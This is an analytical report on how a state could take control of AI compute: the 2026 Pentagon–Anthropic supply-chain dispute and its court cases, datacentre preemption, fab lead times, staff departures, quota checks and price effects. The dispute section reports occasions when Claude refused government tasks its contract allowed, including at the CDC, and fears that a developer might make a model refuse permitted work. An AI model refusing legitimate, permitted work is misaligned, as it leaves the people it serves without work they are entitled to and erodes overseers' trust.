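The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Defense Department take the lead on agreements with cloud companies and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). The aim is to prepare the department for a significant conflict.

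The plan instructs government departments and imposes no duty on companies, so the recommendation alone neither hindered companies nor gave the government control over them. It does not specify an amount of compute, a price or a test for what counts as an emergency.

An agreement's effect on other customers would depend on those terms. If the department could displace any other job and check what the machines were running, it would control the machines covered by the agreement. If the provider promised only to look for spare capacity, the agreement would be closer to an ordinary contract.

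An agreement made in advance would avoid some of the practical problems of a rated order. The department and the provider could choose suitable machines, arrange security clearances and test military software before the department needed the machines. They could also agree on how much notice other customers would get.

But the provider would have less legal protection, because the DPA's shield against damages claims would not cover an ordinary contract with the Defense Department. For protection, the provider would need a priority rating on that contract or a clause in its commercial contracts allowing it to withdraw machines in an emergency. A business that rents accelerators could check for such a clause before signing.

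Two other recommendations in the plan could make a compute quota less necessary. One is to build high-security datacentres for the military and intelligence agencies, which would give the government more computing capacity of its own. The other is to develop a financial market for compute, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities. A department could then buy capacity in advance, although it might still find none for sale in a severe shortage.

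### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic to get different terms of use for Claude. It did not demand accelerators or reserved capacity.

**The contract limits**

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest public account, based on mostly undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025, national security users had a separate version, Claude Gov, available through other companies' platforms. In July 2025, the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

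Anthropic's usage policy for military work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department planned to offer Anthropic's model Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

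Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth told him that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised these concerns or would have a veto over the department.

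**The threat and the ban**

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. (Whether the Act allows that is unsettled, as the section on priority orders explained.)

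Judge Lin noted that the threatened Defense Production Act order would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threatened designation treated it as a danger. Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February, and the department chose the designation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to do so, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

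Afterwards, Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him they were "very close".

**The two court cases**

The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which partly explains why the cases had opposite results.

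| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

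In San Francisco, the department first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The department then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

Judge Lin did not find that convincing either. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. She also ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

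The Washington court gave more weight to Anthropic's influence over how its models behave. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

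*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. The example the government used repeatedly in San Francisco came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

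The Washington ruling could affect many companies besides Anthropic. Every AI developer shapes its models through training and supplies the later versions. If that is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the department could probably designate almost any AI supplier that refused its terms. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, claiming that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

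**The position in late November**

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in the executive's favour, which is a small sample.

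On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan website. He said most companies in the department's supply chain help to develop weapons, so a model they cannot use for that work is a risk. He also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

### What the dispute cost Anthropic and its customers

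Government users were the first to lose access to Claude. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on a shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models.

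On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. She left the Defense Department free to change suppliers lawfully, and the second designation remained in force. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend that designation. MeriTalk reported that the court saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court's *Order* (2026) lists the same three judges who decided the case in September.

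**Example: a contractor with three kinds of work**

A software company uses Claude for a Defense Department contract, an Agriculture Department contract, and a product it sells to hospitals.

Under Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, military contractors would have to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether or lose their military business. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for work with other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

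Since the September ruling, the department can exclude Claude from its own contracts. But according to Mondaq, a contractor does not have to remove it until a contracting officer gives specific written instructions. The company could therefore keep using Claude for the hospitals and the Department of Agriculture, and for the defence contract until it receives those instructions.

The company might still drop Claude everywhere, because maintaining two AI systems costs more than maintaining one. It would then be following the wider ban voluntarily, even though a court has ruled that ban unlawful.

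**The effect on revenue**

Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%. It also expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. The government did not rebut these figures, but they are projections of losses without the injunction, not measured losses.

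The July 2025 military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the projected loss was at least 20 times that amount. Anthropic therefore expected most of the damage to come from other agencies, contractors and private customers.

The dispute with the Pentagon did not deter investors. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. The injunction had blocked the broadest measures for almost eight months, so this does not show that a full ban would have been harmless. Anthropic still claims that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in business.

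By the tests used here, the designation was friction, because Anthropic still decided which jobs ran on the machines it rents. The designation drove customers away but left Anthropic with the machines, whereas a compute quota lets a developer keep its customers but leaves it fewer machines to serve them. Because compute is in short supply, Anthropic could probably use the freed capacity for other customers or for research.

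A Defense Production Act order to supply Claude to the military without restrictions would have gone further, because Anthropic could not lawfully have refused it. But the order would have changed the terms only for the military. Other customers would have lost capacity only if the military had then used Claude much more.

### The White House accord and the foreign datacentre tax

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. It gives officials no control over workloads, and the only friction it adds is the modest cost of the audits.

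Gizmodo reported that in early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The office could make the government's existing powers over companies easier to use, since different departments currently handle chips, electricity and military orders, but it does not by itself add any legal power.

In November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI datacentres abroad. According to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, he had not yet told his staff about the idea, and it was unclear how the government would enforce the tax. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Trump's party had just lost heavily in elections for both houses.

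For now, the threat is at most a minor obstacle, creating some uncertainty for companies planning foreign sites. If it worked, more of the world's new compute would be in the United States, where American priority and electricity orders apply directly. Foreign governments would have fewer machines at home to requisition in an emergency, and their businesses would depend more on capacity that the US government could reserve first.

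Companies might also struggle to build the same capacity at home. About three-quarters of voters in the November elections opposed a new datacentre in their community, according to an Associated Press poll. The Senate has passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which would help supply electricity but wouldn't necessarily reduce local opposition.

### What the threats achieved

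Anthropic still refused the clause two days after the government threatened a DPA order, and it has not accepted it since, even after losing its military work.

The day after the threat, Rozenshtein reported that several other developers had already accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced its own agreement at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The threat cannot explain the agreements made before it, and the prospect of military contracts may have been reason enough for those companies to sign. The department could do without Anthropic largely because it had these alternatives.

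The announcements of 27 February had faster effects than the legal process. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours, four days before Hegseth signed the designation. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships stall without clear guidance on what the rules required. They also feared that the government might treat them the same way.

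The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. CNBC reported that the military had relied on Claude during the war in Iran even after the talks failed. These needs probably limited how far officials would go and may explain why Trump threatened penalties if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

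If the government wanted compute, a threat might work better on a cloud company than it did on Anthropic, which refused because the clause conflicted with its founding purpose. A provider that rents out accelerators would probably have no such objection, and its legal case would be weaker, so it might well agree before any official issued an order. Customers who lost access to their machines would then have no order to challenge in court, and might never learn why it happened.

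## Engineering evidence: how fast fabs and datacentres can be redirected

Once a company has agreed to hand over capacity, or an order compels it to, the speed of the change depends on the equipment. Software decides what a datacentre runs, so its operators can switch a machine to another job in minutes. A fab needs months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips, and nobody can swap their design for another part of the way through. An official who took charge of both, with cooperative staff and suppliers, could probably do the following:

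- **Within an hour:** pause training runs and low-priority jobs, and give their machines to state jobs that are ready to run.
- **Within a month:** clear most of a datacentre for a new user, and send finished accelerators to different buyers.
- **Within a year:** change the mix of chips that existing fabs make, if the designs exist and there is enough memory and packaging.
- **Within five years:** build a new fab and bring it into full production, but possibly not develop a new manufacturing process.

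### How a datacentre decides what runs

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler on two Meta research clusters with a combined total of about 24,000 accelerators. Each group of researchers has a quota, the largest number of accelerators it can hold at once. The scheduler ranks waiting jobs by priority, which depends partly on the project's allocation and the job's age. Once a job has run for two hours, the scheduler may preempt it, stopping it to make room for another.

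A larger quota would let a ministry hold more machines but would not free any. Higher priority would get it the next free machines, but it might have to wait for them, because Meta's clusters were 83% and 85% busy on average and a job could run for up to seven days. To take machines from work already running, the ministry would need preemption.

A large training job needs all its accelerators at the same time, because they exchange results as they work. If an official takes 500 accelerators from a run that uses 4,000, the whole run stops until it can restart on replacement machines or engineers adapt it to run on fewer. An order that lets the operator choose the machines will therefore usually disrupt less work than one that names particular racks.

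Commercial clouds already sell capacity that they can take back, called spot capacity. It typically costs 60–90% less, according to *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a cluster of 10,365 accelerators at the Chinese company Alibaba. Spot customers typically get about 30 seconds' warning when higher-priority work arrives. A state could take spot capacity first without breaking a promise to anyone.

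A state that took only spot capacity might not get much at a busy time of day. In October 2024 the share of spot jobs that Alibaba's scheduler evicted ranged from about 2% in quiet hours to 94% at the worst late-morning peak, because higher-priority customers were already reclaiming the machines. The higher-priority class includes language-model training and live inference, and the scheduler does not evict either. To take machines from those customers, the operator would have to create a still higher class for the state. The software change is probably small, but it would remove the guarantee those customers had paid for.

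### Pausing training and reducing inference

An operator can stop a training run without losing it, because the software regularly saves a checkpoint. This is a copy of the model's weights and the other information needed to continue. An orderly stop works like this:

1. The scheduler warns the job that it is about to lose its machines.
2. The job finishes its current step and saves a checkpoint to separate storage.
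3. The job ends, and the operator clears the machines and loads the state's software and data.
4. The training run goes back into the queue. When machines are free, it loads the checkpoint and continues.

If there is no time to save a new checkpoint, the run loses the work done since the last one. A run on 20,000 accelerators that saves a checkpoint every hour would lose half an hour of work on average, or 10,000 accelerator-hours, worth $20,000 at the assumed price of $2 an hour. The developer loses far more if the state then keeps the machines for 30 days, which takes away 14.4 million accelerator-hours, worth $28.8 million.

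Inference is less tolerant of a sudden stop than training. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing accelerators between models, explains that training jobs can typically wait for minutes, whereas a live service must be back within seconds and may hold requests that it cannot run again. But a popular service runs many separate copies of its model, so the operator can stop sending requests to one copy, let it finish its current work, and release its machines while the others continue. If enough copies remain, customers get slower answers or tighter limits instead of an outage.

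If an official needs machines for only a few days, pausing training first would usually harm commercial deployment least. The choice is harder for a longer period, because pausing a training run may delay next year's product.

*ModelLess* also describes an earlier scheduler, Lyra, that lends idle inference machines to training jobs and takes them back when customers return. A ministry could borrow machines in the same way at night for work that can wait.

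### What the Colossus 1 handover shows about speed

The best public example of a whole site changing users is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which SpaceX rented to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported the deal on 6 May. Anthropic said it would get access to more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators "within the month".

This was a promise, so it does not prove that every machine arrived on time. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports lower fees in May and June while capacity was increasing, so the transfer was probably gradual. Conditions were also favourable. Both companies wanted the deal, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX's AI business had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. An official facing a reluctant owner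 and a site full of customers would probably take longer.

SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays in the connection between the site and two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The network was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. Anthropic is using the site for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A state that seized 220,000 accelerators might similarly find that they suit only some of its jobs.

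### What slows a transfer between users

**Reserved capacity**

Many large customers reserve machines for months or years. Under the terms in SpaceX's share prospectus, Anthropic's rental would last until May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies have since changed the terms. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a commentary on their filings by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), two agreements allow notice only from January and March 2027. A government that relied on these clauses could not have the machines before April 2027.

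A reservation is more a legal obstacle than a technical one. The operator can override it in the scheduler, and under a priority-rated order the operator would have to do so if it had no other machines to offer.

**Encryption**

Cloud customers commonly encrypt their stored data and models, and some keep the keys themselves, so an official who controls the building may be unable to read or run a customer's model. The operator can still remove the customer's job and start another without decrypting anything. Encryption therefore matters a great deal to a government that wants a particular model, but very little to one that only wants accelerators.

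**Network layout and chip type**

On Meta's clusters, a group of 20 servers with a total of 160 accelerators shares the fastest connections, and traffic between groups must pass through another layer of switches. Large training jobs need machines that are close together on the network. Even on a small scale, a block of machines is harder to obtain than the same number separately. At Alibaba, jobs that needed eight accelerators had a median wait of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as jobs that needed one.

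The software must also suit the chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, but its engineers have adapted its programs to all three. A ministry whose program runs only on Nvidia chips could not use a hall full of TPUs until someone rewrote part of the program.

**Security clearance**

Classified work normally needs an approved building, an isolated network and cleared staff. Background checks alone can take months, and an ordinary commercial datacentre may also need physical changes. Ministers could relax some of these rules in an emergency, but that would make the datacentres easier targets for foreign intelligence services. The state could instead run unclassified work on commercial machines and keep classified work at sites it has already approved.

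**Training and inference sites**

A site built for training has fast links between thousands of accelerators and can be far from any city. An inference site needs good connections to its users, but the links between its machines may be weaker. The state can easily run inference on a training site, but a very large training run on scattered inference machines would be slow and might not work at all.

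**Example: 15,000 accelerators at short notice**

A cloud provider has 100,000 accelerators. Spot customers are using 8,000 of them, which are scattered in small groups across the site. One training run uses 12,000 in a single hall, and live services use the remaining 80,000. A ministry orders 15,000 for an urgent cyber defence programme.

The provider evicts the spot jobs and pauses the training run. This frees 20,000 accelerators, including all 12,000 in the training hall, although the provider needed only 7,000 of those. If the ministry has thousands of small jobs, such as scanning separate programs for weaknesses, they can start within the hour. The provider can then return the 5,000 spare accelerators to spot customers, but the training run stays paused unless its developer can adapt it to run on fewer accelerators.

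If the ministry instead wants to train one large model on all 15,000, the provider has to use a neighbouring hall as well, because only 12,000 are close enough together. It has to move live services out of that hall a few copies at a time and check that the network can join the two halls, which could take days.

### From wafer to accelerator

To make an accelerator, a fab builds circuits in layers on a blank silicon wafer, using a set of patterns called masks that are specific to one chip design. Workers then test the chips and cut up the wafer. A packaging plant joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and another factory puts the finished accelerator into a server.

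In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said chips spend about 12 weeks in the fab on average, and advanced chips up to 14–20 weeks, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. Packaging and testing could add another six weeks, for a total of up to 26. These figures cover chips in general, and AI accelerators are more complicated to package than most.

Fabrication takes a long time because much of the process is repeated for each layer of the chip. A wafer can go through as many as 1,400 steps, and each layer takes roughly one to two days. At a day and a half per layer, a chip with 80 layers would spend 120 days, or about 17 weeks, in the fab. The wafer spends most of that time waiting for a machine to become free.

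Because wafers spend so long waiting, a fab can speed up an urgent batch, known as a "hot lot", by moving it to the front of each queue. This works well only while few batches are urgent, since every hot lot delays the others. If officials marked half of the wafers as urgent, they would repeat the inflation of priority ratings seen in 1942.

**What an order can change**

Finished accelerators are the quickest to redirect. An Nvidia accelerator works as well for a ministry as for the company that ordered it, so an official could reassign a shipment in days. Chips that have left the fab but still need packaging could follow within weeks. EmbeddedRelated quotes one chipmaker, Pericom, that could turn such chips into finished products in three weeks or less, although its products were much simpler than accelerators.

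A chipmaker's inventory normally includes wafers that are still in production, so it is not equivalent to a stockpile of this kind. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and attributed that quarter's increase to the start of its newest process.

A government order can change which wafers already in the fab are processed first and who buys them, but not which product they become. A half-finished phone processor cannot become an accelerator, because its lower layers already follow the phone chip's design. Some chipmakers stop wafers part-way and finish them later as one of several products, but those products are variants of a single design.

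An order could also require a fab to make accelerators instead of phone chips on the next wafers it starts. This would work only if the accelerator's designers had already prepared it for the same manufacturing process, and the first additional chips would arrive five or six months later. TSMC has some room to move capacity between processes, and is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. Moving a design to another company's process would take much longer, because engineers would have to redo much of it. TSMC told investors that it now starts work with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to a transcript on SemiWiki.

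**Packaging and memory**

Making more processor wafers does not increase accelerator output if memory or packaging capacity is scarce. Suppose a fab makes enough processors each month for 100,000 accelerators, the packaging lines can handle 80,000, and the memory makers supply enough for 70,000, so the industry can finish only 70,000. If an official doubles the number of processor wafers, output stays at 70,000 and the unused processors pile up. If the official instead finds memory for another 20,000 accelerators, output rises only to 80,000, because packaging then becomes the limit.

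Memory supply is difficult to increase quickly. The makers build memory in their own fabs and stack several chips on top of one another, and production takes months. An accelerator company also has to test each supplier's memory with its own processor before relying on it. In the short term, the state could obtain more only by taking another buyer's share.

Nvidia has already committed to buy much of the future supply. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in one quarter, Fortune (2026) reported in February. A government that wanted accelerators quickly would probably do better to take Nvidia's place in the queue, or take its finished chips, than to place its own order with each supplier.

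**New capacity**

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, as quoted by SemiWiki. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives estimates from the engineering company Exyte that construction takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. On these estimates, an American fab ordered in December 2026 would be built by early 2030 and reach full production in 2031 or 2032. Faster permitting could shorten this, because the permit process accounts for part of the American delay.

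A government with less time would do better to claim output from a fab that is nearly ready. TSMC plans to start making 3-nanometre chips at a new fab in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona fab in the second half, and in Japan in 2028, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A new manufacturing process takes even longer. Wei estimates five to seven years from development to full production.

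New datacentres face similar delays because of electricity. IFP, an American think tank, reports that a new transmission line takes ten years on average and that the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold its output beyond 2030. A government can speed up permits and move a datacentre forward in the queue for turbines, but, as with chips, another buyer would then wait longer.

### A fab depends on suppliers abroad

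A state that seizes a fab cannot make foreign suppliers support it. The most advanced fabs need lithography machines from ASML and many other machines from American and Japanese companies. They also rely largely on Japan for photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that transfers each pattern to the wafer. The machine makers supply spare parts and software, and keep their own engineers at or near the fabs.

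A fab can tolerate very little error in its chemicals. In 2019 one faulty batch of photoresist forced TSMC to scrap a large number of wafers, reducing its revenue that quarter by about $550 million. A government could not safely replace a missing chemical with the nearest domestic product until the fab had tested it, and the fab would lose some wafers in testing.

Service engineers are easier to withdraw than machines. In October 2022 new US export rules stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and American equipment makers recalled staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. YMTC kept producing, which suggests that a plant can run without foreign engineers for some time if its own staff know the machines well, although repairs and expansion become harder.

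An official can stop a leading fab immediately by cutting its power or stopping shipments, but a sudden stop could ruin wafers that have taken months of work. Keeping the fab running depends on foreign cooperation, which broke down quickly in the Nexperia dispute. How long it could run without foreign support is uncertain and would depend on its stocks of parts and chemicals.

### Staff who can leave

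The strongest practical objection to seizing an AI developer is that its staff might resign. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard makes this argument from a few years of technical work at a leading laboratory. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a better model, so progress depends on the judgement of a small number of researchers. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers could leave for a competitor. Many are rich and care more about the purpose of their work than about another pay rise.

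The essay describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces a laboratory to retrain its model. The staff comply but work more slowly, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month. The company reorganises, investors become nervous, customers see its products fall behind, and the government is left with a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

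Some of this is persuasive. The DPA's priority power does not cover employment contracts, and no order can make a researcher have good ideas. The essay also cites Meta, which hired leading researchers with very large pay packages and still did not regain a place among the top laboratories. But the essay is a single insider's account and an imagined sequence of events. It contains no measurement of how many people would leave, and some might stay to help in a war or a serious cyberattack.

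**Running a model and building the next one**

The objection is much weaker if the state only wants to keep an existing model running. That requires the weights, serving software, suitable machines, and engineers to deal with faults, but not the researchers who designed the model. No developer appears to have published how many people this takes, but cloud companies already run models this way when they offer Claude through their own services.

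The state would first need the staff who run the datacentre. In a cluster of thousands of accelerators, parts fail often enough that Kokolis and colleagues treat failure as a certainty. Meta's software checks every server at least every five minutes and removes faulty ones, because one bad machine can stop a job that uses thousands. Customers could notice within days if these staff left, but might not notice the loss of the research team until a competitor released a better model.

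By jhallard's estimate, a model that the government obtained today would fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. This would hardly matter in a 90-day emergency, but a government that planned to own a laboratory for years would need to keep most of the laboratory's researchers or accept that its models would soon be out of date.

The essay acknowledges a counterargument, that laboratories are trying to automate research. A laboratory that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research process would be much easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, because governments have long experience of putting pressure on executives. If automation continues, the threat of resignation will probably protect laboratories less each year.

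### How a state could check a quota

A quota that reserves machines for the state is easier to check than a cap on private use. A ministry can test reserved machines by submitting a job and measuring how fast it runs, but to check a cap it has to look for work that somebody may be trying to hide.

**Usage logs**

Cloud providers' existing records can probably show a job's size and type, but not finer details such as whether the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, could one day let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

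Logs can miss a large job that a customer has divided between several accounts or providers. They are also reliable only if the company that keeps them is honest. And a log may show that a ministry's contractor used 30,000 accelerators without showing that it used them for a commercial product.

**Power metering**

An electricity meter provides evidence of accelerator use that is independent of the scheduler. At about 1,000 watts each, 30,000 busy accelerators draw around 30 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. If a hall with that many accelerators draws only 8 megawatts, most of them are probably idle. Changes in power use over the day may also indicate the type of work, since inference demand rises and falls with customers' working hours, while a long training run continues through the night.

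The state cannot tell from a meter who the customer is or what a job is for, and pointless calculations can look the same as useful ones. A meter on the grid connection also does not measure power from on-site generators, so the state would need one inside the building as well.

**Inspectors**

Inspectors can count the machines, compare their serial numbers with the owner's records, and check that the reserved hall has the promised network. Heim and colleagues criticise the 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act for lacking practical means such as random inspections.

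Inspections are most useful for detecting a false count of machines, which logs and meters might not expose. An inspector looking at a rack cannot see which program it is running, and the owner could change the job after the visit. Inspections also reveal nothing about sites the government does not know about.

**Hardware-based reporting**

Some recent accelerators can produce a signed statement that identifies the chip and the basic software it has loaded. Engineers could extend this so that chips also report their location or how much work they have done. No government is known to enforce a compute quota in this way.

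Such a system would miss older chips that lack the features it needs, and any chips from a maker that refused to take part. An owner who holds a chip for years could also try to tamper with it. Adding the features to new designs would take years, but the world's stock of compute is growing so fast that new chips would soon make up most of it.

None of these methods reliably shows what the work is for. A government that wants to control what computing power is used for would need staff who can examine the jobs, with either the customer's permission or the legal power to require access.

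### The quickest intervention for each asset

The times in the table are estimates. They assume that the state has the necessary legal power and that the operators cooperate.

| Asset | Quickest effective intervention | Likely time | When friction becomes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators used for training | Save a checkpoint, pause the run and start a state job | Minutes to an hour | The state can preempt any job and check the scheduler's records |
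| Accelerators used for inference | Release copies of the model one at a time | Minutes to hours | The state decides how many copies each service may keep |
| A whole datacentre | Move the tenants out and load the new user's software | About a month, or longer if the owner resists | The state's staff or appointees run the scheduler |
| Power supply | Disconnect the site | Minutes | Disconnection alone never lets the state choose between jobs |
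| Finished accelerators | Send shipments to another buyer | Days to weeks | The state names the buyer and can track the delivery |
| Memory and packaging | Give one accelerator maker another's place in the queue | Weeks to months | The state sets each buyer's share of the output |
| A working fab | Move planned wafers forward, then change the mix of new ones | Weeks for existing wafers, five or six months for new ones | The state chooses which wafers start, and foreign suppliers keep supporting the fab |
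| An existing model | Run a copy on machines that the state controls | Hours to weeks, depending on the software and encryption | The state holds usable weights and has staff who can run them |
| A research team | Offer contracts that persuade people to stay | Weeks | The state can set research priorities without losing the people it needs |
| A new fab | Pay for construction and speed up permits | Three to five years | The state holds an enforceable right to the output |

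## Calculating what a compute quota does to commercial deployment

A compute quota takes machines from a company, but the company's customers lose only what it passes on to them. An invented AI developer that sells access to its own model shows how much that could vary. The assumptions are:

- The developer has 100,000 identical accelerators, and any of them can run any job.
- It uses 50,000 to serve customers and 50,000 for training and research.
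- Every machine is busy, and no new ones arrive.
- The state reserves 20% of the machines and uses all 20,000 from the first day.

| Who gives up the machines | Left for serving | Left for research | Change in serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 50,000 | 30,000 | None |
| Both equally | 40,000 | 40,000 | −20% |
| Serving only | 30,000 | 50,000 | −40% |

A quota generally leaves commercial deployment untouched if the state takes no more machines than the developer has idle or in research, the state's jobs can run on those machines, and the developer gives them up first. In this example, the limit is 50% of the developer's machines. A 60% quota would take at least 10,000 machines that serve customers, whatever the developer preferred.

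### Prices

Suppose every provider loses 20% of its serving capacity at once, and prices rise until demand fits the machines that remain. The size of the rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant:

new price ÷ old price = (new capacity ÷ old capacity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

At an elasticity of −0.5, a 20% cut in serving capacity multiplies the price by 0.8⁻² = 1.5625, a rise of about 56%. At −1, it multiplies the price by 0.8⁻¹ = 1.25, a rise of 25%. A 40% cut would raise prices by 178% at an elasticity of −0.5 and by 67% at −1.

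Customers would bear the loss, and providers would not necessarily lose money. At a price elasticity of demand of −1, providers' revenue from customers stays the same, and at −0.5 it rises by 25%, even before the state pays for the machines it uses.

Two estimates of the real elasticity differ widely. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Their preliminary short-run estimates are just above 1 in absolute value. At an elasticity of −1.1, a 20% cut in supply would raise prices by about 22%.

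*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. With that figure in the formula, prices would rise between 24-fold and 87-fold, which is not credible. The study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so its figure does not measure how customers respond when one model's price rises.

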